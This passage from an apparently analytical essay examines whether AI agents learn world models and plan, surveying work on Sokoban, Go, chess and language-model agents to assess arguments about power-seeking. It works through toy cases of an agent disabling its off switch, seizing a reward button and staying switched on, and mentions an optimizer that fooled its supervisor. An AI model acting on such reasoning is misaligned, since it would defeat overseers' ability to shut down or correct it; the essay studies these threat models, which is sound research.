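| Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tells different places apart (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
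| Valid routes, detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |

The network that was good at finding shortest routes became nearly useless when one turn in ten went wrong. The random-walk network performed far better, though its map was also defective. The street plan that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions included streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers.

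The variety of the random walks probably explains much of the difference, though the network trained on them was also about 17 times larger and had about 30 times as many training sequences. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a third network of the same size as the random-walk network, trained on 31 million near-shortest routes, scored only 0.24 at telling places apart.

These results are compatible with the theorem, because a task can take many steps without being deep enough for the theorem to imply that the agent has learned a world model. Driving to an address may take dozens of turns, but the theorem counts it as a goal of depth 1, because its only stage is to reach the destination eventually. The error bound applies only from depth 2 upwards, and the result about short-sighted agents covers only goals that must be met at the next step, so neither settles what the taxi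 network has to learn.

A later experiment found an even larger gap between prediction and understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different wrong formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out the distance between planet and sun.

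*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together, and did so poorly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. Training a network to predict can therefore produce quite different kinds of model, depending on how the network is built.

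The orbit experiments are less relevant to power-seeking than the taxi experiments. The orbit experiments involve no agent, so the network has no opportunity to learn the consequences of actions.

A result on the board game Othello suggests that networks instead learn as much about the world as their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers and other networks on game records, and the networks almost always predicted legal moves. When they trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. Nayebi makes the same point about the theorems, arguing that no result of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

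### Shutdown and the two readings

An agent's goals may well never test whether it distinguishes permanent shutdown from other states, and the original theorem doesn't cover this case. Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, but an agent that has been switched off for good can't reach any other state. This is an inference from the assumption, not a result in the paper, but the proof shows why the assumption matters. The robot can push the door ten times because it can always return to it, but an agent can't repeat a permanent shutdown. An off switch that only pauses the agent doesn't break the assumption.

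It may be possible to close this gap. Suppose some action leads to permanent shutdown 10% of the time, and an agent's goal is to be either shut down on its first attempt or still running after $s$ attempts. Survival is the better bet up to 21 attempts and shutdown from 22, so the value of $s$ at which a competent agent switches would reveal the risk. Cifuentes uses similar but simpler bets. But the agent would have to be good at goals that include getting itself shut down, and few developers would have reason to train for that.

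How far the outcome-optimization reading remains separate therefore depends on what the agent is competent at. It remains separate for narrow agents, such as the corridor robots and the evolution strategy that fooled its supervisor. Each had a single task, so the theorem does not apply to them.

For agents that succeed at a wide variety of goals with many stages, the reading is largely the same as the predictive-knowledge one. The theorem shows only that such an agent encodes knowledge, while the predictive-knowledge reading requires that its choices draw on that knowledge. But an agent of limited size that handles so many goals very probably does draw on it. The catastrophe claim is about agents of this sort, since taking control of humanity would involve many stages, most of them unfamiliar.

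Competence across a range of goals is evidence of a world model only for the parts of the world those goals depend on. An agent could run a warehouse very well, with an accurate model of every shelf and lorry, and have learned nothing about its own off switch or the people who control it. Carlsmith's requirement of strategic awareness concerns exactly this part of the world, so an agent's success at long tasks is evidence of strategic awareness only if the tasks depend on such awareness.

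## What does explicit search add to the case for power-seeking?

Explicit search is the most straightforward way for an agent to combine a new fact, such as the addition of an unfamiliar off switch, with what it already knows.

### A switch the robot has never met

In the corridor example, a robot gets 10 points for reaching a goal, an operator halts it half the time, and it can spend 1 point beforehand on disabling the switch. A planner with a model of the corridor would proceed like this:

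1. It lists the available plans: walk straight in, or disable the switch and then walk in.
2. It uses its model to predict the possible results of each plan and how likely each result is.
3. It works out the average reward, which is 5 for walking straight in and 9 for disabling first.
4. It carries out the first step of the best plan, observes what happens, and starts again.

The planner ends up doing what the Sarsa robot learned to do by trial and error. Now suppose the operator stops using the old switch and installs a new one on the opposite wall, which the robot can also disable at a loss of 1 point. Someone adds these facts to the planner's model. Before it moves, the planner calculates 5 for walking straight in, 4 for disabling the old switch (which now loses a point without any benefit) and 9 for disabling the new one. It disables the new switch on its next run.

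The Sarsa robot still has a value of 9 stored for disabling the old switch, so it keeps disabling a switch that nobody uses, and the operator keeps halting it, until that value falls below 5. Suppose its table gets an entry for the new button, starting at zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, the robot has to try the button 20 times before that entry rises above 5, and it tries the button only when it is experimenting. It needs about 2,000 runs if it tries it on one run in a hundred, and it never learns if it has stopped experimenting. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* makes the general point that model-free methods have to relearn their policy when the environment starts to work differently.

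The planner can act at once only because its model includes the new switch. If the model still contained only the old switch, the planner would make the same mistake as the Sarsa robot.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists use a similar test for whether an animal is acting from habit. They train it to press a lever for food, then make the food undesirable, for example by pairing it with poison, and watch whether the animal keeps pressing. They call the pressing goal-directed if the animal stops and a habit if it continues. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, the psychologist Adams first found that moderately trained animals stop, while overtrained ones continue. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* explains that a habit links a situation directly to a response, so it changes only gradually, after repeated feedback.

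*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* treats model-based and model-free learning as formal versions of goal-directed and habitual control. When the left-hand parcel dropped from 4 points to 1, that was in effect a devaluation test for the two delivery robots at the fork. The new off switch is a variation on that test, because it changes the results of the robot's actions but not the value of the goal.

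The devaluation test is easy to misread. In several experiments, people learned to press keys for two kinds of food and then ate one of them until they were full. Most kept pressing for that food, even after only one day of training, and some researchers concluded that they had formed a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with 107 participants in which the devalued outcome cost money. Far fewer people kept pressing, and those who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to.

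The same caution applies to AI. An agent that ignores a new off switch may be acting from habit, may not understand the switch, or may have a goal that shutdown doesn't affect. We learn more if the agent disables an unfamiliar switch at the first opportunity, because a habit tied to the old switch couldn't explain that.

### How much search adds in Go

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind (2017) trained entirely through games against itself, gives a sense of how much search can contribute. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the search that the program runs before each move:

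1. It starts from the current position and follows the tree of continuations it has already examined. At each point it takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions it has reached through that move, and $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P(s,a)/(1+N(s,a))$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of earlier visits.
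2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it.
3. It uses this evaluation to update the averages and visit counts of all the moves that led there.
4. After many repetitions, it favours the move it has visited most. In training it ran 1,600 repetitions per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

The bonus directs the search towards moves that the network rates highly or that the search has hardly examined, so the program can ignore most continuations. Silver and colleagues also let the network play without search, always choosing the move it gave the highest probability. They rated it against several versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

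| Player | Searches before moving | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's neural network. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, the full program would win more than 100,000 games against the network alone for every game it lost. But the network alone is rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015, and would win nearly two in five games against it.

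The network is this strong because it learned from search. Training adjusted it to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the improved network guided a better search in the next round. An agent can therefore benefit from earlier planning even if it no longer plans. This partly overcomes a limit of learning by trial and error, which would almost never find a long route to power. A planner could find such a route in its model, and a network trained to imitate the planner might then follow it without searching, at least in situations similar to those the planner had examined.

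### Planning that nobody programmed

An agent may also learn to search without having a search routine to imitate. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a model-free method to train recurrent networks on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They judged planning by its effects, expecting a planner to cope with many new layouts, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, their best network solved 99% of unfamiliar levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate futures. On harder levels, making the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised its success rate by about 5%. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

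Sophisticated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this type. They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test whether it acts on them, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never use and the longer one as the way to start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route. It gives a range because they repeated the test at each of the network's three layers.

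| Plan altered | Patterns learned from the network | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where it pushes a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as these internal plans emerged in training. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appears within 70 million steps, then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones. Perhaps the network learns to solve the medium levels without the extra time, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the results of its search.

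*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the planning in a similar network to particular connections. Some of these encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. The connections carry out the search from both boxes and targets that Bush and colleagues had described, and they cut back paths that run into obstacles. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold these paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks.

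Two more recent papers support the general picture. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied Bush and colleagues' method to new Sokoban agents. A four-layer network started with more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up over the next few moves, so it evidently kept planning while it acted. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The agents recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings on average, though they missed that the network searches from both ends and did less well on interventions. They may have remembered parts of the published paper, but other systems built on similar models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memory is unlikely to be the main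 explanation.

The evidence for planning is weaker outside puzzles with a visible grid. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents to find food and avoid predators in a large world of which they could see only a small part. The agents explored in widening loops and later took direct routes back to patches of food they had found. An agent can return to a remembered place without comparing alternatives, so this behavior may not be planning, even though it looks like it.

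A network can also plan correctly and then do something else. The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead even when the program's external search is turned off. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves began a line with a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal activity away from a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

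By analogy, an agent might find a plan for gaining power but not act on it because training had made it cautious. Search alone is therefore not enough to support the behaviour claim, that the agent will seek power. But the chess result is only partly reassuring, because the winning plan was still there once the caution was gone.

### What does a searching agent try to get?

A search needs some criterion for comparing plans. Turner and the pseudonymous writer gwern have argued about whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning would use reward itself as that criterion.

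In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that trained agents generally don't aim at reward. He was considering model-free methods, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training gives it no particular reason to want the button pressed. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

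Gwern replied that the argument does not carry over to model-based agents. A planner can work out how to get reward in a way it has never tried, just as the planner in the corridor handled a switch it had never encountered. If it compares plans by how much reward they would bring, pressing the button itself is an excellent plan. Gwern added that how the planner is trained makes no difference, because it would still plan when it acted even if an evolution strategy had tuned all its parameters.

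Turner partly agrees. He accepts that a system optimizes reward if it mostly searches for plans and scores them directly by reward. He does not expect this of a tree search that relies on a neural network to evaluate positions. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the computation at the time of acting is search.

AlphaGo Zero shows why the evaluation matters. Its search usually stops long before the end of the game, so it compares moves using the network's estimates of the chance of winning. Training fits these estimates to real results, and in ordinary positions the difference between the two hardly matters. But in a very unusual position, the search would favor moves with high estimates even if the estimates were wrong. The Sokoban network's internal criterion also differs from its reward. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues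 found that the network's scores for paths ignore length. It tends to choose short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

Gwern is right that search lets an agent pursue reward in ways that training never reinforced. But the agent will do so only if its search scores plans by reward, or something close to it, and Turner is right that training doesn't guarantee this. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked one way training might lead to this: a language model may already have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning might strengthen them.

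This dispute matters less to the power-seeking arguments than one might expect. A planner that wants reward has a reason to take control of the button, and one that wants rubbish in bins may have a reason too, since whoever controls the button can change what the planner wants. Turner makes this point in his essay and credits it to Quintin Pope. Either planner would also have a reason to stay switched on.

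### Planners that seek no power

A chess program that models only the board, as AlphaGo models only Go, can search millions of positions, none of which includes its off switch. Within the game it pursues something like power, because capturing pieces and controlling the centre help in most positions. One could say that this is instrumental convergence, and that it is harmless only because the program's model is so narrow.

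That seems right, but the model's scope is easy to keep narrow in chess and much harder in an agent that does office work, which has to predict what people and computers will do. Limiting the agent's actions isn't always enough either. Suppose a chess program can only make chess moves, but its model includes the audience and predicts that the organisers will switch the program off once people get bored. If its goal is to win as many games as possible, it might choose flashier moves to keep the audience watching.

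Designers could instead give the planner a broad model and exclude power-seeking plans from its search. In the corridor, they might forbid it to disable any switch. The planner would then choose the best remaining plan. Suppose it could avoid the operator by waiting until lunchtime, which would lose it 2 points. Its expected score would be 8 points for waiting and 5 for walking straight in, so it would wait. A Sarsa robot that had never tried waiting would walk straight in. A rule against evading the operator in *any* way would be safer, provided the planner could recognise all the ways of doing so.

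A planner may also be harmless because its predictions are poor. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three agents with learned world models on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the agents learned from images, their predictions for the cart went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Two of the three could still earn high rewards, possibly because their policies had learned to compensate for the faulty model. An agent built around a world model may therefore depend on its predictions much less than its design suggests.

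This is some evidence against long-range scheming by agents of that kind. The evidence is weaker for an agent that plans in larger steps, such as sending an email and waiting for a reply, because it doesn't have to predict the physics of every movement in between.

### Could learned knowledge do the same work?

Some stored knowledge allows an agent to pass the devaluation test without searching. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, build on a method called the successor representation. For each state $x$, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit every other state $y$ from then on, with later visits counting less. If $M_{x,y}$ is this number and $r_y$ is the reward in state $y$, the value of $x$ is

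$$V(x) = \sum_y M_{x,y}\, r_y$$

The agent can learn $M$ gradually from experience, much as it would learn a table of values. When a reward changes, it can recalculate every value immediately, as *Reward Bases* points out. A delivery robot that had learned $M$ would turn right at the fork as soon as it knew that the left-hand parcel was worth only 1 point.

The robot would still fail to account for the new off switch. Its stored visits are $M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots$, where $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The new switch changes $T$, but the stored $M$ still implies that disabling the old switch leads safely to the goal. The robot would have to relearn $M$ from experience.

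To deal with the new switch at once, an agent needs knowledge that applies to switches it has never seen, but it may not need search. A network that had learned from thousands of examples what off switches do might recognise a new one and respond immediately, just as AlphaGo Zero's network plays strong moves in unfamiliar positions. When the response is short and resembles something the agent has learned, such knowledge could support the behaviour claim about as well as search does.

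Explicit search strengthens the claim that an agent will seek power, but mainly in unfamiliar situations, and only if the agent's model covers the relevant facts and nothing removes or overrides the resulting plan. It doesn't strengthen the claim that the agent has an incentive to seek power, because that claim holds however the agent chooses its actions.

Explicit search contributes most to the catastrophe claim, because disempowering humanity would take a long series of unfamiliar steps, many useful only because of later ones, against people who would respond. Learned knowledge might still achieve much of what search does. On the hardest Sokoban levels, one of Guez and colleagues' networks solved 80% in under 48 minutes without any external search. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours. If this pattern holds generally, explicit search matters most for the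 hardest problems, and taking control of humanity would presumably be one of them. The search could be a routine that someone wrote or one that a network learned.

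## Which of the three readings do current language-model agents satisfy?

A language-model agent could search in more places than a Go program can. The model can write out several plans and compare them before it acts. Its network might also look ahead internally while it produces each word. The scaffold, the program that feeds the model observations and runs its tool calls, can have the model predict the results of several actions before choosing one.

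### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. Some of this text records what people did and what happened next. In a log from a computer terminal, for instance, someone types a command that deletes a file, and the next listing of the folder no longer includes it. To predict the command, the network has to learn what people tend to do in that situation, which amounts to a policy. To predict the listing, it has to learn what the command does, which amounts to a world model. Zhu expresses this as a formula. If $h$ is the history so far, $g$ the task, $a$ the next action and $o'$ the observation that follows, then

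$$p(a, o' \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o' \mid h, a, g)$$

The first factor on the right is the policy and the second is the world model. A single network can learn both just by predicting the next token. Zhu cautions that this doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

Next comes reinforcement learning, usually with a policy-gradient method. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the change to the network's parameters $\theta$ after one attempt is

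$$\Delta\theta \propto A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $A$ is the attempt's score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts fix a bug and score 1, while the rest score 0, then $A$ is 0.75 for those two and -0.25 for the others. Nothing in the formula predicts what the computer will do next, so by the textbook definition the method is model-free.

Finally, developers put the model in a scaffold, which also controls what it sees at each step. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, point out that the standard chat formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of downloadable models, delete the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt. The model sees its past actions and their results, but has to work out its plan again at every turn.

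People who call such an agent model-free are describing its reinforcement learning, while those who call it model-based point out that the network had already learned a lot about what actions lead to before that, and can use this knowledge when it acts. The two descriptions are compatible, just as model-free training was compatible with planning in the Sokoban network.

Some developers now also train agents inside a learned simulator. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model to predict what terminals, websites, phones and other environments return. They used it to simulate about 4,000 environments in which a second model practised tasks such as scheduling and sorting email. The second model's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. An agent trained this way resembles DreamerV2, because it learned from a world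 model's predictions but doesn't have to consult them when it acts.

### Plans written in words

Written reasoning can contain everything the explicit-search reading requires: candidate plans, predictions of their results, and a choice based on those predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan et al., 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent had to heat an apple and put it in a bin. It was holding the apple in front of an open microwave with an egg inside. In its reasoning, it predicted that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't in it, considered the stove, and then decided to try the microwave anyway. The microwave worked, so the agent's prediction was wrong, and the agent had acted against that prediction.

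Such comparisons were rare in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that Che and colleagues started from. They had another model label Qwen's reasoning at 300 steps of the game. Qwen compared rival actions in 7.7% of steps when the game supplied a list of possible actions, and in 1.0% when it had to come up with the actions itself. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 12.3% and 2.0%.

Models trained to reason at length probably weigh their options more often. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Some of these changes may come from comparing moves, but others could just be noise while the model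 has no clear preference.

### Does the plan drive the action?

A model could write a sensible plan and then act for unrelated reasons. Carlsmith therefore requires that planning drive the agent's behaviour. He expects this of the agents that companies are trying to build, because a system that can carry out a week-long coding project has to make plans and follow them. Researchers can test whether a plan drives behaviour by deleting or replacing the reasoning and seeing what the agent does.

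Mouseli and Moayedi asked two small models to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background process occasionally flipped a file's lock and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its prompt. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, 1.4% to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 22.8% when it didn't. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 3.4% to 4.8% with reasoning and 15.2% without.

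The reasoning might have helped only by giving the network more time to compute. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text where the reasoning would go. The table shows how often the attempts that followed broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
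| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Dots gave the network just as many tokens to compute with but made almost no difference. The accurate table helped, but much less than the model's own reasoning. The model often moved a file even though the table listed it as locked. Reasoning seems to help partly by connecting the facts to a decision.

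In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3.5-9B ever moved the locked file when the original reasoning was left in place. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the models apparently followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do. When the lock had flipped since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

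One of their experiments resembles the new off switch in the corridor, because a fact changes and the agent either adjusts at once or continues as before. After the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, an announcement implied that it was now locked. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 with it. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran the reverse case, in which a file became unlocked, and scored how well the agent's choices followed the change, with 1 for a perfect response and 0 for no net response. Fresh reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.07 to 0.33. Numbering the announcements to help the model tell them apart then roughly halved the unsafe moves. Reasoning therefore gives the agent some of a planner's ability to respond to a new fact, but this model was still far from reliable.

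Okcu and colleagues also transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and then made the agent choose a move. It tended to follow the transplanted text. Their interruptions suggest that the earlier part of the reasoning matters most, because the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens. The model may use much of the later text to check or justify a choice it has already made.

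How much the text controls the action also depends on training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports results for a model trained to judge which of two actions is better. The model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% without it, so it usually didn't need the text. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time and the trained one only 28.25%.

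These experiments are evidence that agents meet Carlsmith's condition for some decisions, at least when the models are small. Carlsmith's 2021 account allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan individually, like the three programs that together plan for a company. So an agent as a whole can plan even if the model produces each word only because the text resembles plans in its training data. The agent has planned if the text compares options by their likely results and the action follows the text's conclusion.

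### Looking ahead without words

An agent could also plan inside its network, where the plan can't be read as text. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its network already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word, and this representation helped shape the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote words that led up to "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

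Other models do less of this. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two parts of planning a word. In forward planning, a representation of the word causes the model to write it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the planned word. Qwen-3 14B does both over a very short distance. In a sentence about someone who handles financial records, it writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant".

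Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger Qwen models switch to a different rhyme when writing couplets. This worked about 40% of the time for the largest model, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the words in the original line did. The models had planned the rhyme in advance but, for the most part, had not chosen the earlier words to lead up to it.

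In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models choose a rhyme at the line break by replacing the network's activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then adopted the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, even though a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from their activity at the same point. These two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so a classifier can detect a plan that the model doesn't use. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly reports signs of planning at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

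Choosing a rhyme several words ahead is a modest kind of planning. The network had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", but it didn't have to predict how anything outside the poem would respond to either. Larger models may do more planning than this. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with model size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it, because the model's own earlier words then affect how well it does.

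*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, roughly measures how much models can do without written reasoning. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes, and the length of question that leading models can answer at that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A person can do some planning in three minutes, but the measurement doesn't show how much of the models' hidden computation is planning.

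### Scaffolds that simulate

Developers can also build the search into the scaffold. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a scaffold that prompts a language model to predict what each candidate action in ALFWorld would change before the agent acts. The prompt forbids the model from recommending an action, which keeps forecasting separate from choosing. After the agent acts, the model reports whether the prediction matched what happened. An agent that chooses by these predictions satisfies the explicit-search reading almost by construction, although it looks only one action ahead.

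*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes a scaffold for agents that use websites. Its predictor takes one proposed action and forecasts the next page, events up to the next milestone, or everything up to the end of the task. The agent can then reconsider the action. Because the predictor examines only one proposal, this is closer to checking a plan than to searching among several.

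How well such scaffolds work depends on how accurate their predictions are. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well whole plans carried out in simulation work in the real environment. They trained a small language model to simulate four environments, let agents attempt complete tasks in the simulation, and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table compares the success of these replays with GPT-5's success when it worked in the real environment from the start.

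| Environment | Worked in the real environment | Replayed from the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 91% | 87% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 68% | 61% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 100% | 100% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 51% | 31% |

A household plan made entirely in simulation worked almost as well as one made with real feedback, but a shopping plan worked much less often. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to the open-ended variety of search results, which the simulator could not reproduce. The agents did not compare plans, so the experiment tests whether a simulator is good enough for search but doesn't measure how much search would help. Long searches in a simulator are likely to go wrong outside well-structured environments.

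### Knowing what an action will do

The predictive-knowledge reading requires an agent to know what its actions lead to and to use that knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested the first requirement directly by asking models to predict exactly what an environment would return after an action.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
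| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | 99.9% | 99% | 71% | 79% |

Exact matching is a strict test because it can count a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs. This probably explains part of the improvement from three examples, which show the model the environment's phrasing. Even so, a general-purpose model often correctly predicted what would happen without any training on the game, and a much smaller model learned to predict two of the environments almost perfectly.

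The Qwen Team used a less strict test with 2,170 cases from real work in terminals, software projects, web search, phones and other settings. Another model compared each prediction with what the environment returned and scored it out of 100 on criteria such as factual accuracy and consistency, so the scores are not percentages of correct predictions. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.59, and the team's own specially trained model averaged 58.71. GPT-5.4 scored 66 on software work but only 37 on web search, where a good prediction requires knowing what is on pages the model hasn't opened.

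Some of this knowledge seems to be general. When the Qwen Team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal predictions alone, its score on software work rose from 52.0 to 63.5, and its score on search rose from 20.2 to 32.0. They conclude that the model learned how environments in general respond to actions. But the improvement appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may mostly have learned to express what it already knew.

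Predictions are still weak in some areas that matter for long tasks. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the output of machine-learning code without running it. Its predictions agreed with the real output about 59% of the time, or 63% when it also had to predict some further details of the run. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that errors accumulate when a model bases one prediction on another.

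It is harder to show that agents *use* what they know. Che and colleagues trained copies of the same model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. They rewarded one copy for matching the actual observation, another for matching an observation from an unrelated moment in the game, and a third by coin flip. They measured how well each copy predicted and how often it completed a task in one attempt.

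| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success with a list of actions | Success without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46% | 11% | 0.02% |
| Matching the true observation | 57% | 37% | 9% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27% | 35% | 15% |
| A coin flip | 53% | 30% | 14% |

The copy that learned to predict wrongly played the game nearly as well as the one that learned to predict correctly, and played better when it had to think of actions itself. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better predictions. All the trained copies issued fewer commands that the game couldn't carry out and repeated themselves less.

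The agent with the apple was the one trained on unrelated observations. It wrongly predicted that the microwave wouldn't work, and then used it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an agent first predicts and then acts on the prediction, but it doesn't show that the agents acted without predictive knowledge. Training may have changed what the model wrote when asked for a prediction without changing the knowledge it used to choose actions.

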